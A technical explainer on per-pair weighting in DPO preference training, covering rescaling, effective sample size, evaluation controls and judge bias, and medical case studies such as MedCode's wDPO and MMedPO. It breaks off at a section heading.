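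Adam cancels most of the effect of multiplying the loss by a constant, but rescaling the weights still matters. If the loss has an SFT term, a mean weight of 1.9 nearly halves that term's relative strength. Training code also commonly caps the size of each gradient before passing it to Adam, and scaling up the loss makes gradients reach the cap more often. If the weight multiplies Δ, its mean changes the average β, and no optimizer corrects for that change.

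The mean should come from the whole dataset. If developers divide by each batch's mean instead, a light pair gets a weight of 1 in a batch of light pairs but only 0.31 in a batch of four that includes one heavy pair.

Clipping keeps the weights between a lower and an upper limit. A lower limit of zero is necessary when scores can be negative, because a negative weight would train the policy to prefer the rejected response. An upper limit stops a few pairs from dominating training, but it also removes any differences between weights above it. Rescaling should come after clipping, because clipping changes the mean weight.

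### How many pairs the weights leave

The effective sample size measures how much data a set of weights leaves in use:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, Σw is 100 × 10 + 900 × 1 = 1,900 and Σw² is 100 × 100 + 900 × 1 = 10,900, so n_eff is 1,900² / 10,900, or about 331. If the gradients of the pairs are independent and equally noisy, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over about 331 pairs. Unlike rescaling, clipping the weights changes n_eff.

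| Weight of the 100 heavy pairs | Their share of the total weight | Effective pairs | Noise relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 331 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 36% | 576 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 25% | 800 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1.00 |

A small effective sample makes overfitting more likely. With a weight of 10, three epochs initially train the model on each heavy pair about as much as thirty epochs of plain DPO would, and a large model can easily memorise 100 pairs. Labelling errors in those pairs also count for more. If ten of the heavy labels are wrong, they make up 1% of the data but 5% of the total weight.

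The effective sample size changes during training because DPO also multiplies each weight by σ(−Δ). If the policy learns the heavy pairs first and reaches Δ = 2 on them while the light ones are still at 0, the effective sample size rises to about 880. If the heavy pairs have wrong labels and stay at Δ = −2 while the light ones reach 2, it falls to about 126. Developers can track this by replacing w with wσ(−Δ) in the formula.

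A low effective sample size is not always a problem. If the 900 lightly weighted pairs were all like the phrasing pair, training on the other 100 alone would lose nothing useful. The formula measures noise and cannot show whether the weights favor the right pairs.

### Weights that depend on the policy

When a weight is computed from the policy's probabilities, the policy can lower its loss by lowering the weight. Suppose the weight is σ(Δ), the probability p that the policy gives to the recorded label. The loss is −p log p, which is 0.36 at p = 0.3, 0.23 at p = 0.1 and 0.05 at p = 0.01. Below p = 0.37, the loss falls as p falls, so training pushes the policy towards the rejected response.

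The remedy is to treat the weight as a constant when computing each update, so that no gradient flows through it. Xu and colleagues do this in MWPO. Khorasani and colleagues constrain their learned scales, which serves a similar purpose.

If a weight grows when the policy is wrong, letting gradients flow through it does not reverse the update, but it does give the pair more influence than the weight implies. With a weight of σ(−Δ), the loss gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.42 at Δ = 0 if gradients flow through the weight, and 0.25 if they are blocked.

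Developers must also decide how often to recompute the weights. Weights based on human ratings or a frozen model's scores need to be calculated only once. Weights based on Δ are useful only after some training, because every pair starts at Δ = 0 and would get the same weight. Recomputing at every step keeps these weights current, but it also lets early mistakes reinforce themselves, as in the example of the pharmacists' labels.

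A compromise is to update the weights between stages of training. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) give each chosen recording a score s from 0 to 1 for how likely it is under the model, relative to the model's own output. The weight is 4s(1 − s), which is highest for recordings of intermediate likelihood. They compute the weights with a frozen copy of the model and hold them fixed while training continues.

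### Weighting the loss or the sampling

The most direct implementation multiplies each pair's loss by its weight before averaging over the batch. Some training libraries return only the average, and multiplying that by the mean weight is not equivalent. The alternative is to draw pairs with probability proportional to their weights and apply the ordinary loss.

Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) implemented both loss weighting and weighted sampling to train *MARD*, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts how two drugs interact, including the mechanism and which drug acts on the other. A process reward model scores each step of a response's reasoning, and a pair's weight is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. If the training library exposes a separate loss for each pair, the code multiplies that loss by the weight. Otherwise, it switches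 to weighted sampling, though developers can make it stop with an error instead of switching.

The clipping gives 11.4% of the pairs zero weight, which removes them from training and can discard correctly labeled pairs. For example, some rejected responses in MARD's data are copies of the chosen response with only the final answer altered, so the label is correct by construction. These pairs still get zero weight if the reward model does not score the altered answer lower.

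The table gives average results over three runs with different random seeds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score across seven types of interaction, where F1 accounts for both missed and false predictions.

| | Macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.651 | 0.009 |
| Plain DPO | 0.727 | 0.014 |
| DPO with weighted sampling | 0.781 | 0.011 |
| DPO with weighted loss | 0.797 | 0.004 |

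Weighting the loss improved on plain DPO by almost as much as plain DPO had improved on SFT. Riyazat and colleagues do not rescale the weights, so the mean weight is below 1 and the weighted loss is smaller overall. The smaller loss cannot explain the whole gain, because weighted sampling, which uses the full loss on every pair it draws, also clearly beat plain DPO.

Sampling gave more variable results. In the example with weights of 10 and 1, a light pair has a 59% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, and the missing light pairs differ from run to run.

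### Ruling out other explanations

A weighted run can beat DPO for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice of pairs. Four controls test the main alternatives.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO with retuned β and learning rate | The weights only made training stronger or weaker |
| The same weights, shuffled among the pairs | Any uneven weights would have helped |
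| Plain DPO on the highest-weighted pairs | Removing bad pairs was enough |
| Several seeds for every method | The difference was chance |

Shuffling the weights is a demanding control because it keeps their mean, maximum and effective sample size the same and changes only which pair gets which weight. Random weights from another distribution, like those in the test of TIS-DPO, do not keep these the same. If the weights correlate with length, developers can also shuffle them only among pairs of similar length, so that a gain over the shuffled weights cannot come from length alone.

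The filtered run needs to be compared with a run on a random subset of the same size, trained for the same number of steps. For MARD, training with plain DPO on only the pairs with nonzero weight would show how much of the gain comes from removing the zero-weight pairs and how much comes from the graded weights on the rest.

Retuning matters because DPO's results depend heavily on the learning rate and β. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of the two. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise comparison results into points, the best and worst settings for the 4-billion-parameter models were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on SFT by only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings left the model below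 its SFT starting point.

The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, so DPO run with a β copied from an earlier paper is not a tuned baseline. Validation loss is also a poor way to choose settings. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest validation loss, its chat performance was on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst.

An experiment with speech models compares the effects of β and weighting more directly. Vu and colleagues trained a model with DPO and with WPO, which weights pairs by their likelihood under the policy, and measured the share of words that a speech recognition program got wrong.

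| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% |

Changing β changed the error rate by more than 20 points, while weighting changed it by 4.2 points at β = 0.01 and 0.2 points at β = 0.1. WPO looks like an improvement at β = 0.01, but both methods did far better at 0.1, where DPO was slightly ahead. The untrained model's error rate, 3.87%, was lower than that of all four trained models.

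*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing the learning rate or β had only a modest effect on results when a small model learned to recognise paraphrases.

Testing every combination of three learning rates and three values of β for both DPO and the weighted method takes 18 runs. Running three seeds each for DPO, the weighted method, the shuffled weights and the filter adds 12 more. The tuning runs can stop early, since Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after 20–30% of training were informative. Stopping them at 30% reduces the total from 30 full runs to the equivalent of about 17.

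### Which gains survive

The component tests in *RainbowPO* also show the effect of further tuning alone, which raised plain DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.9% to 43.7%. Of the individual components, only length normalization gave a larger gain, at 2.4 points. The full RainbowPO recipe reached 51.7%, so most of its lead over plain DPO remains after DPO is tuned.

Much less of that lead can be clearly attributed to weighting. When tested alone, the per-pair scaling factor lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 points with GPT-4 as judge and raised it by 2.3 points with Llama-3-70B. When it was added last to the full recipe, the gain was 3 points with GPT-4 but only 0.6 points with Llama-3-70B. The components also interact, as rejection sampling made length-normalized DPO worse but had not harmed plain DPO.

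Zhao and colleagues tuned the recipe one component at a time and chose some settings by their results on AlpacaEval 2 itself. A method with more settings has more chances to fit the benchmark this way, so part of the remaining lead may not carry over to other prompts.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K word problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests. Four variants that Li classes as weighting or calibration methods ranged from 4.0 points below DPO to 3.9 points above it. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, but it was the best method in a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

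These results are weaker evidence against weighting than they appear. Li used each method's published default settings, so neither DPO nor its variants performed at their best. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with that much variation in both methods, a variant would have to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected test. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs because a bug gave every run the same data order. The preference pairs came from word problems with checkable answers, so the experiment did not test whether weights help with subtle differences in quality.

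Some changes to DPO beat a carefully tuned baseline. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selected DPO's settings on held-out prompts, without using the test scores. On Qwen3-1.7B, controlled versions of DPO, which follow a schedule during training, won 83.6–87.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 72.1% for DPO. On Llama3-8B, they won 69.5–77.5%, compared with 67.1%. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which changes how DPO uses a margin, reports beating SimPO even after several rounds of tuning SimPO. Both results show that changing the loss can help, but neither isolates the effect of weighting some pairs more than others.

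### When the scorer is also the judge

If the same model sets the weights and judges the results, its biases can look like progress. For example, a scoring model that favors long answers can teach the policy to write at length. If that model then judges the policy, and its bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer, the policy wins 62% of comparisons against shorter answers that are just as good.

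The problem is worse when the model overlooks an error, such as the wrong unit in the dosing pair. When it later judges the policy's answers, it misses the same error there, and the failure never appears in the results. Another model from the same family may also miss the error because its developers trained it on similar data.

A judge from a different family is therefore a minimum requirement. Mahadik and colleagues compared a Qwen judge with a Gemma judge. The two judges' rankings of the settings agreed closely for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but the correlation was −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Even close agreement does not rule out a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for confident prose. The judge must also stay the same across a comparison. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which reports tuning experiments for an open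 model, warns that scores from its different judges are not comparable.

Checks that need no judge avoid the problem. MARD's macro-F1 compares predictions with entries in DrugBank, a database of drugs, so a reward model's biases cannot raise it directly. MARD also measures the average score from the same reward model that set the weights, but an improvement in that score would be much weaker evidence that the weighting helps. Where no such database exists, people have to judge the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls human evaluation the gold standard but notes that it is expensive and hard to scale.

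### Errors that a win rate hides

Even with an unbiased judge, the win rate may not show whether weighting fixed subtle errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 20 of which ask for a dose, and DPO gets the unit wrong in ten of them. A weighted policy corrects all ten and is otherwise equally good. It wins all of those ten comparisons instead of five, which raises its win rate from 50% to 50.5%. That gain is well within the standard error of 1.6 points. A change in style that wins 55% of comparisons would raise the win rate ten times as much, even if the policy made more mistakes with units.

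In experiments, models have improved on general benchmarks while getting worse at specific skills. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained with a Skywork reward model improved strongly on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but got worse on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate also depends on the test. For their 4-billion-parameter model, it was five times as high for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as for chat.

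Developers who want to fix subtle errors therefore need a separate test for them. For the dosing pair, the test could be a set of new questions about drugs prescribed in micrograms, with a program or a pharmacist checking the units. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% with 80% reliability takes roughly 430 questions for each model.

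## Weights tuned to one domain

Medical calculation suits pair weights better than most tasks. One wrong coefficient can ruin an otherwise correct answer, and a program can check the result, so a pair that the model barely distinguishes is rarely mislabelled. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, built MedCode around these two facts. It trains a language model to write a short program that calculates the answer, and its weighted loss, wDPO, gives more weight to such close pairs of programs.

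### Pairs made from the model's own errors

Suppose a doctor needs a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A MedCode model reads the patient's notes and writes a Python script that fills in the GFR formula with the patient's age, sex and blood values. An interpreter runs the script, so the model does no arithmetic. The model is trained on reference scripts for 9,766 questions from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculators.

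After SFT on these scripts, Ming and colleagues build preference pairs in three steps:

1. They draw 1,000 training questions and have the model write a script for each. They repeat this with new draws at eleven levels of sampling randomness.
2. They run the scripts and keep those that crash or give a wrong answer.
3. They pair each faulty script, as the rejected response, with the reference script for the same question.

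This produces about 1,500 pairs. Many of the faulty scripts differ from the reference in a single coefficient, patient value or unit conversion. For example, the GFR formula multiplies the result by 0.742 for women, and a faulty script might use 0.942.

### How wDPO weights a pair

Let a and b be the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and the rejected script. The weight is

w = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

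If a is larger, the right-hand side simplifies to 2b/(a + b), or 2/(1 + a/b). Since a/b = e^(ln a − ln b), this equals 2σ(−(ln a − ln b)). If b is larger, a and b swap places, so in general

w = 2σ(−|ln a − ln b|).

The version with logarithms is also safer to program. A 300-token script with an average probability of 0.7 per token has a probability of about e^(−107), which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

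The full loss gives the remaining weight to an SFT term:

L = −w log σ(Δ) − (1 − w) log π_θ(y_c | x).

| Gap in log-probability | Likelier script is ahead by a factor of | DPO weight w | SFT weight 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.013 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.00009 | 0.99991 |

Because of the absolute value, the weight doesn't depend on which script the policy makes more likely. A policy that assigns the wrong script 22,000 times the probability of the correct one therefore gets almost no DPO update from the pair, just like a policy that has already learned the pair perfectly.

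The SFT term's gradient does differ between these two policies. At the token where the scripts diverge, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct token. That quantity is close to 1 if the policy is badly wrong and close to 0 if it is right. Raising the correct token's probability also lowers the other tokens' probabilities in proportion to their current values, so most of the decrease falls on the wrong coefficient. SFT is therefore a reasonable substitute for DPO when the scripts differ in one number.

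The SFT term probably dominates on most other pairs too, because DPO's gradient is multiplied by β and the SFT gradient is not. With β = 0.1, the DPO term initially pushes up the chosen script's log-probability with a strength of 0.05w, compared with 1 − w for the SFT term. The SFT term is already stronger at a log-probability gap of 0.1, and at a gap of 0.5 it is more than six times as strong. At that β, wDPO is mostly SFT on the reference scripts, with a DPO correction for near-ties.

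Ming and colleagues compute the weight from the policy's own probabilities, not from the ratios to the reference model that make up Δ, so it can differ between pairs even before training starts, when every Δ is zero. They treat it as a constant in each update and recompute it after each epoch. They train for two epochs, so each pair has only two weights over the run.

### A net gain of ten answers

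On the 1,048 test questions, wDPO raised LLaMA3-8B's average accuracy from 54.39% to 55.34% and Mistral-7B's from 57.92% to 59.73%. Most of MedCode's improvement comes from writing code. LLaMA3-8B reached only 33.37% when Ming and colleagues trained it to answer directly.

The averages hide large changes within LLaMA3-8B's results. The published percentages and the total of 1,048 imply the following numbers of questions.

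| Category | Questions | Correct after SFT | Correct after wDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 326 | 216 (66.3%) | 234 (71.8%) |
| Physical measurements | 241 | 223 (92.5%) | 202 (83.8%) |
| Dates | 60 | 16 (26.7%) | 20 (33.3%) |
| Dosage | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 26 (65.0%) |
| Risk scores | 241 | 56 (23.2%) | 55 (22.8%) |
| Severity scores | 80 | 12 (15.0%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Diagnosis scores | 60 | 30 (50.0%) | 35 (58.3%) |
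| All | 1,048 | 570 (54.4%) | 580 (55.3%) |

Dosage accuracy rose from 42.5% to 65.0%, a gain of nine questions out of 40. With 26 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The fall in accuracy on physical measurements is smaller in percentage points but amounts to 21 questions.

At least 36 answers must have changed from wrong to right, and at least 26 from right to wrong. If each of those 62 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a net gain of ten would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If every category counts equally, accuracy rises by 4.1 points instead of 0.95, because the small categories improved most.

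After wDPO, Mistral-7B answered 19 more questions correctly, all on laboratory values. Its scores in the other six categories did not change, which would be surprising if the training had changed many of its answers in those categories.

Ming and colleagues also sorted faulty scripts by hand. Scripts with minor errors (one or two wrong values) fell from 360 to 312, while those with substantial errors, such as a missing step or a crash, rose from 87 to 144. The total rose from 447 to 456, but LLaMA3-8B's accuracy implies that wrong answers fell from 478 to 468, so the two counts cannot cover exactly the same scripts. The shift from minor to substantial errors fits the weight formula, because a missing step changes many tokens, which tends to widen the probability gap, so the DPO term does little to discourage it.

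### What the weight adds and what SFT adds

Ming and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B with and without the weight, and with SFT terms of different strengths. The model scored 54.39% before preference training.

| SFT term | DPO | wDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.36% | 47.68% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 43.13% | 52.17% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 46.28% | 54.20% |
| Adaptive (1 − w) | – | 55.34% |

Comparing the columns isolates the weight, which adds between 6 and 9 points at each strength of the SFT term. Comparing the rows isolates the SFT term, and a fixed term of 1.0 adds 5 points to DPO and 6.5 to wDPO. Making the term adaptive adds another 1.1 points, or twelve answers. (Two of the averages, for plain DPO and for wDPO with a term of 0.5, are one to two points higher than the category scores imply.)

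Only one of the seven runs scored higher than the SFT model, so the weight and the SFT term mostly limit the damage from DPO. Plain DPO cut accuracy on the rule-based questions, which cover risk, severity and diagnosis scores, from 25.7% to 5.2%.

Ming and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both SFT and preference training, but developers usually choose a much lower one for DPO. With a lower rate, the DPO run might have needed less protection. The table also lacks a run that only continues SFT on the chosen scripts. Since the SFT term dominates the loss on most pairs, two more epochs on 1,500 questions the model had got wrong could account for much of the final gain.

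Other preference methods had similar effects on accuracy in these categories. Starting from the same model and pairs, rDPO, ROPO and WPO raised dosage accuracy to between 59% and 64%, and accuracy on physical measurements fell to 82.5% with ROPO and 81.0% with WPO. None of the three gives extra weight to pairs whose two answers are equally likely under the policy, so the better dosage answers and the worse physical measurements seem to come mainly from the mined pairs. wDPO had the best average of the four, but it led ROPO by only 1.1 points.

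### Weights from clinical relevance

A medical weight can also depend on what a response says. In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) train models to answer questions about medical images and write X-ray reports. They weight each pair by its clinical relevance because they think a model learns little from rejecting an absurd answer, such as a gallstone in the lung.

MMedPO uses two kinds of pairs. In text pairs, the rejected response is a wrong answer that sounds medical, written by the model itself or by GPT-4o. In image pairs, the correct text appears twice, once with the original image and once with noise over the diseased area. An image-analysis tool locates that area, and its confidence becomes the pair's score.

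For text pairs, medical language models agree on a score through a debate:

1. One model reads the question and the rejected answer and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how relevant and specific the answer is.
2. The next model sees this score and either accepts it or replaces it.
3. The debate ends when all the models agree. After five rounds without agreement, the score is the average of all the scores so far.

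This could work well for the dosing pair. "50 mg once a day" is relevant and specific, so the pair would get a high weight even if no scorer detected the wrong unit, and the label already records which answer is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues turn the scores into weights by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and clipping the result to between 0.75 and 1.25. Standardized scores average zero, so without a lower limit about half the pairs would have negative weights and train the model to prefer the wrong answer.

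The scale of the scores matters as much as the limits. If standardized scores follow a bell curve, 77% fall below 0.75 and get the minimum weight. The published settings also include a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. If these describe the scores after rescaling, about 57% of pairs keep a graded weight. If they go directly into the formula, every score between 0 and 1 gives zero or less, so every pair gets a weight of 0.75. The rescaled version is presumably the intended one, since only it produces properly graded weights.

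The table shows the effect of the weights. SLAKE and VQA-RAD consist of questions about images. For IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, the model writes chest X-ray reports, and the score measures how closely the wording matches a radiologist's report.

| | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs, no weights | 55.65 | 47.23 | 10.95 | 6.55 |
| Text pairs, one scoring model | 56.09 | 48.67 | 15.67 | 6.58 |
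| Text pairs, debate | 57.53 | 51.14 | 15.86 | 6.86 |
| Image pairs, no weights | 60.59 | 45.94 | 19.30 | 7.17 |
| Image pairs, weighted | 60.88 | 46.97 | 25.00 | 7.24 |

Every weighted score is higher than its unweighted counterpart, but only the gains on IU-Xray are large. Scores on MIMIC-CXR, which tests the same task, hardly change. It is also surprising that weights between 0.75 and 1.25 could raise a score of 10.95 by almost half. Repeated runs would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

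Medical language models also rated the trained model's answers for clinical relevance, the quality that had determined the weights, and favored MMedPO. This is a milder form of the circular judging discussed earlier, because the weights favor pairs whose *rejected* answer looks relevant, so a scorer's bias toward a style does not directly teach the model that style. A greater concern is that the judges may share a limitation with the scorers that set the weights, which are not given the image. A judge with that limitation could give a high rating to a relevant, specific answer about the wrong lung.

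### When the weight rewards a proxy

Neither weight measures how much an error could harm a patient. wDPO measures how close two scripts are in probability, which depends on every token, including the comments. Suppose the policy gives 0.742 and 0.942 equal probability, but the faulty script also has an oddly worded comment that lowers its log-probability by 5. The weight falls from 1 to 0.013, so the comment removes almost all of the DPO training on the coefficient.

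In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested whether better scores on a training target bring better clinical decisions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 patient records from one hospital to write out its reasoning, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

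The reward was a weighted sum over four parts of the answer, with weights that the researchers set by hand.

| Part of the answer | Weight in the reward | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 0.2 | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Treatment method, accuracy | 0.3 | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation protocol, accuracy | 0.3 | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Starting hormone dose, average error | 0.2 | 43.88 units | 44.94 units |
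| Diagnosis, fully correct | 0 | 16.08% | 20.32% |

GRPO had the best automatic scores overall, but the weights poorly predicted what improved. Accuracy on the stimulation protocol fell despite its high weight, and the diagnosis improved even though it had no weight.

Doctors then compared the SFT model's answers, the GRPO model's answers and the original treatment decisions on 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They chose the SFT model's answer as the best 51.2% of the time, GRPO's 26.2% and the original decision 22.7%. On a five-point scale, they also rated the SFT model's reasoning 0.09 points higher and the feasibility of its plans 0.12 points higher, both statistically significant differences. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, and GRPO's answers contained somewhat fewer fabrications.

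The study shows that a medical model can improve on a weighted target while losing doctors' approval. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward covered only final answers, not the reasoning. The study did not follow patients, so it cannot show which model's plans would have worked better. It also tested weights in a reward, not on preference pairs. It is reasonable to infer that wDPO or MMedPO would have the same problem, but nobody has reported a blind comparison by doctors for either method.

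### Errors that never enter the pairs

Weighting pairs cannot emphasise an error that no pair contains. MedCode's model wrote roughly 11,000 scripts to produce its 1,500 pairs. An error that occurs on average once in 10,000 scripts has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of them, however dangerous it is. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs may underrepresent rare and clinically complex errors.

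The mined errors also come from questions the model had already trained on. If the 1,500 pairs include nearly all the faulty scripts, the model failed on about 14% of these questions, compared with 46% of the test questions. Some of the mistakes it makes on new patients may therefore be missing from the pairs.

Running a script does not reveal every error either. Ming and colleagues illustrate a minor error with a GFR script for a 73-year-old man in which the coefficient for women is 0.942 instead of 0.742. The script never uses that coefficient for a man, so it returns the correct GFR of 49.7 and would pass a check of the result. For a woman of the same age with the same blood values, it would return 46.8 instead of 36.9.

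In the infertility study, Liu and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by hand, adding 25 cases for each of two treatments that the SFT model rarely got right. The published rates imply that, on the test set, GRPO identified 12 of 76 cases of one treatment, up from 9, and none of the 16 cases of the other, down from 1.

That these methods leave some errors out follows from how they build their pairs. How often this harms a trained model is still unknown.

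### Fitting one benchmark

MedCode's training and test questions use the same set of calculators, so a model can score well by learning those formulas without getting better at choosing or applying a formula it has not seen. Ming and colleagues note this limitation.

Their other dataset contains invented intensive-care records, and a model has to list and count the measurements above or below a threshold. With wDPO, LLaMA3-8B extracted 83.2% of records correctly, up from 82.1%. But the potassium values all lie between 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L and the carbon dioxide values between 35 and 45 mmHg, which are roughly the normal ranges. The test therefore omits the abnormal potassium and carbon dioxide values that intensive-care doctors most need to find, although its ranges for oxygen saturation and blood pressure include abnormal values.

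Ming and colleagues trained separate models on this dataset, so their results on it do not show whether the gains from MedCalc-Bench transfer. The training and test material overlap, but we can only infer whether wDPO benefits from the overlap more than plain SFT does. Testing both methods on questions that require calculators absent from the training data would settle the question.

### Losing other skills

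Preference training in a narrow domain can damage skills the model already had. LLaMA3-8B lost 21 correct answers on physical measurements, its best category. This may be because a model that rarely fails on a category produces few pairs for it, leaving little training data to preserve that skill.

Liu and colleagues saw a much larger loss with DPO. The share of cases in which their model named at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87.45% to 41.29%. They had cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its value in SFT, so a low rate does not reliably prevent the loss. They attribute the drop to long responses that are largely the same within each pair, which dilute the training signal. Their labels may also have contributed, because the chosen response was always the answer based on the hospital's record and the rejected one was always the SFT model's. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, DPO trained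 the model away from an answer that had both the treatment method and the stimulation protocol right.

The decline has therefore been shown within medicine, but it is not clear that the weights caused it. Unweighted DPO did more damage than wDPO. A narrow target also need not cause damage, since the token weights for radiology reports removed invented examinations while clinical accuracy stayed stable. Neither MedCode nor MMedPO reports results on general conversation, safety or other non-medical skills, so any decline there is only a possibility.

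### Moving to another domain

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them in another. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles as well. A language model compared Llama's summaries with human-written ones.

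| | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.57% | 58.78% |

After DPO, the model did 32 points worse on news than on Reddit, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as overspecialization. But the gap was already 29 points before training. Compared with SFT alone, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so most of the improvement transferred. GRPO did no better than DPO on news, and its gap was only 4 points because it improved less on Reddit.

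DPO can make a model less safe. Karouzos and colleagues first used SFT on a larger model's example answers to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to refuse harmful requests. The model then responded safely to 99.8% of prompts about cybercrime and 95.6% of prompts about violence. When they added DPO, with the larger model's answers as the chosen responses, these rates fell to 74.5% and 63.1%. Two other preference methods caused no such drop.

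A general-purpose judge can also miss a failed transfer. Models trained on an engineering forum seemed to do equally well on cooking questions, although they sometimes answered in an engineer's style. When the judge was told to check whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

All these experiments used unweighted losses. They show that a domain shift can reduce or distort the effects of preference training, but the claim that domain-specific weights make this worse is an inference.

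Reusing a weight formula in another domain is also risky. wDPO gives full weight to pairs whose responses are equally likely, which makes sense when a program has checked the label. In ordinary conversation, the same formula would give a high weight to the phrasing pair, where the annotator had no real preference.

### Separate weights for each domain

Developers who want a model to improve at medicine without losing other skills can train on both medical and general pairs. They then have to decide how often to draw each kind and how much each should count in the loss. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, argue that these two decisions need separate weights.

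Let π_i be the importance of domain i, which the developer chooses. For linear regression, the best loss weight is

w_i ∝ 1/σ_i²,

where σ_i² is the variance of the noise in the domain's labels (σ is not the logistic function here). The best number of examples to draw for each batch is

b_i ∝ π_i w_i v_i,

where v_i measures how much gradients vary within the domain. A domain with reliable labels should count for more. A domain with varied examples needs more of them in each batch, because a few would give a poor estimate of its average gradient. The training code divides each domain's total by b_i, so drawing more examples makes the estimate more precise without giving the domain more influence.

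For example, suppose medical and general data are equally important, but the general labels have four times the noise variance and the general gradients have twice the standard deviation. The medical loss weight is then four times the general one. Examples should be allocated in proportion to loss weight times gradient standard deviation, which gives a ratio of 4 × 1 to 1 × 2, so a batch of 96 should contain 64 medical examples and 32 general ones. The variance of the combined gradient is 10% lower than with 48 of each.

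Salmani and colleagues tested estimated versions of both weights on regression problems and on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels wrong in one of two groups. On the digits, the loss weights improved accuracy, but the sampling weights did not help because the images in the two groups were too similar. The method is untested on language models, and the researchers point out that it assumes independent examples, but successive tokens in a text depend on one another. It also treats disagreement as noise, so it could give too little weight to a domain where experts have good reasons to disagree.

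### Mixing in general data

Karouzos and colleagues provide the best evidence for mixing. When they included news articles in the SFT stage but still ran DPO only on Reddit preferences, the win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 68.5%, and the win rate on Reddit fell by only about two points. They did not mix human-annotated news preferences into DPO, so this is indirect evidence for adding general preference pairs.

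They also had a larger model write summaries of news articles and trained on these as the chosen responses. The win rate on news reached 78.5%, and a tenth of this data worked almost as well. But the summaries became repetitive. About 10% followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. A medical model trained on general pairs made this way could become repetitive in the same way.

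Mixing in general pairs can also fail because of the weights. If two general answers of 200 tokens differ by an average of only 0.05 in log-probability per token, the total gap is 10. wDPO would then give the pair a DPO weight of 0.00009, while a pair of scripts with one uncertain coefficient could have a weight close to 1. The general pairs would contribute almost nothing to DPO, however many the developer added. The developer can avoid this by setting the balance between domains separately and using the pair weights only within each domain.

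### Limits and outside tests

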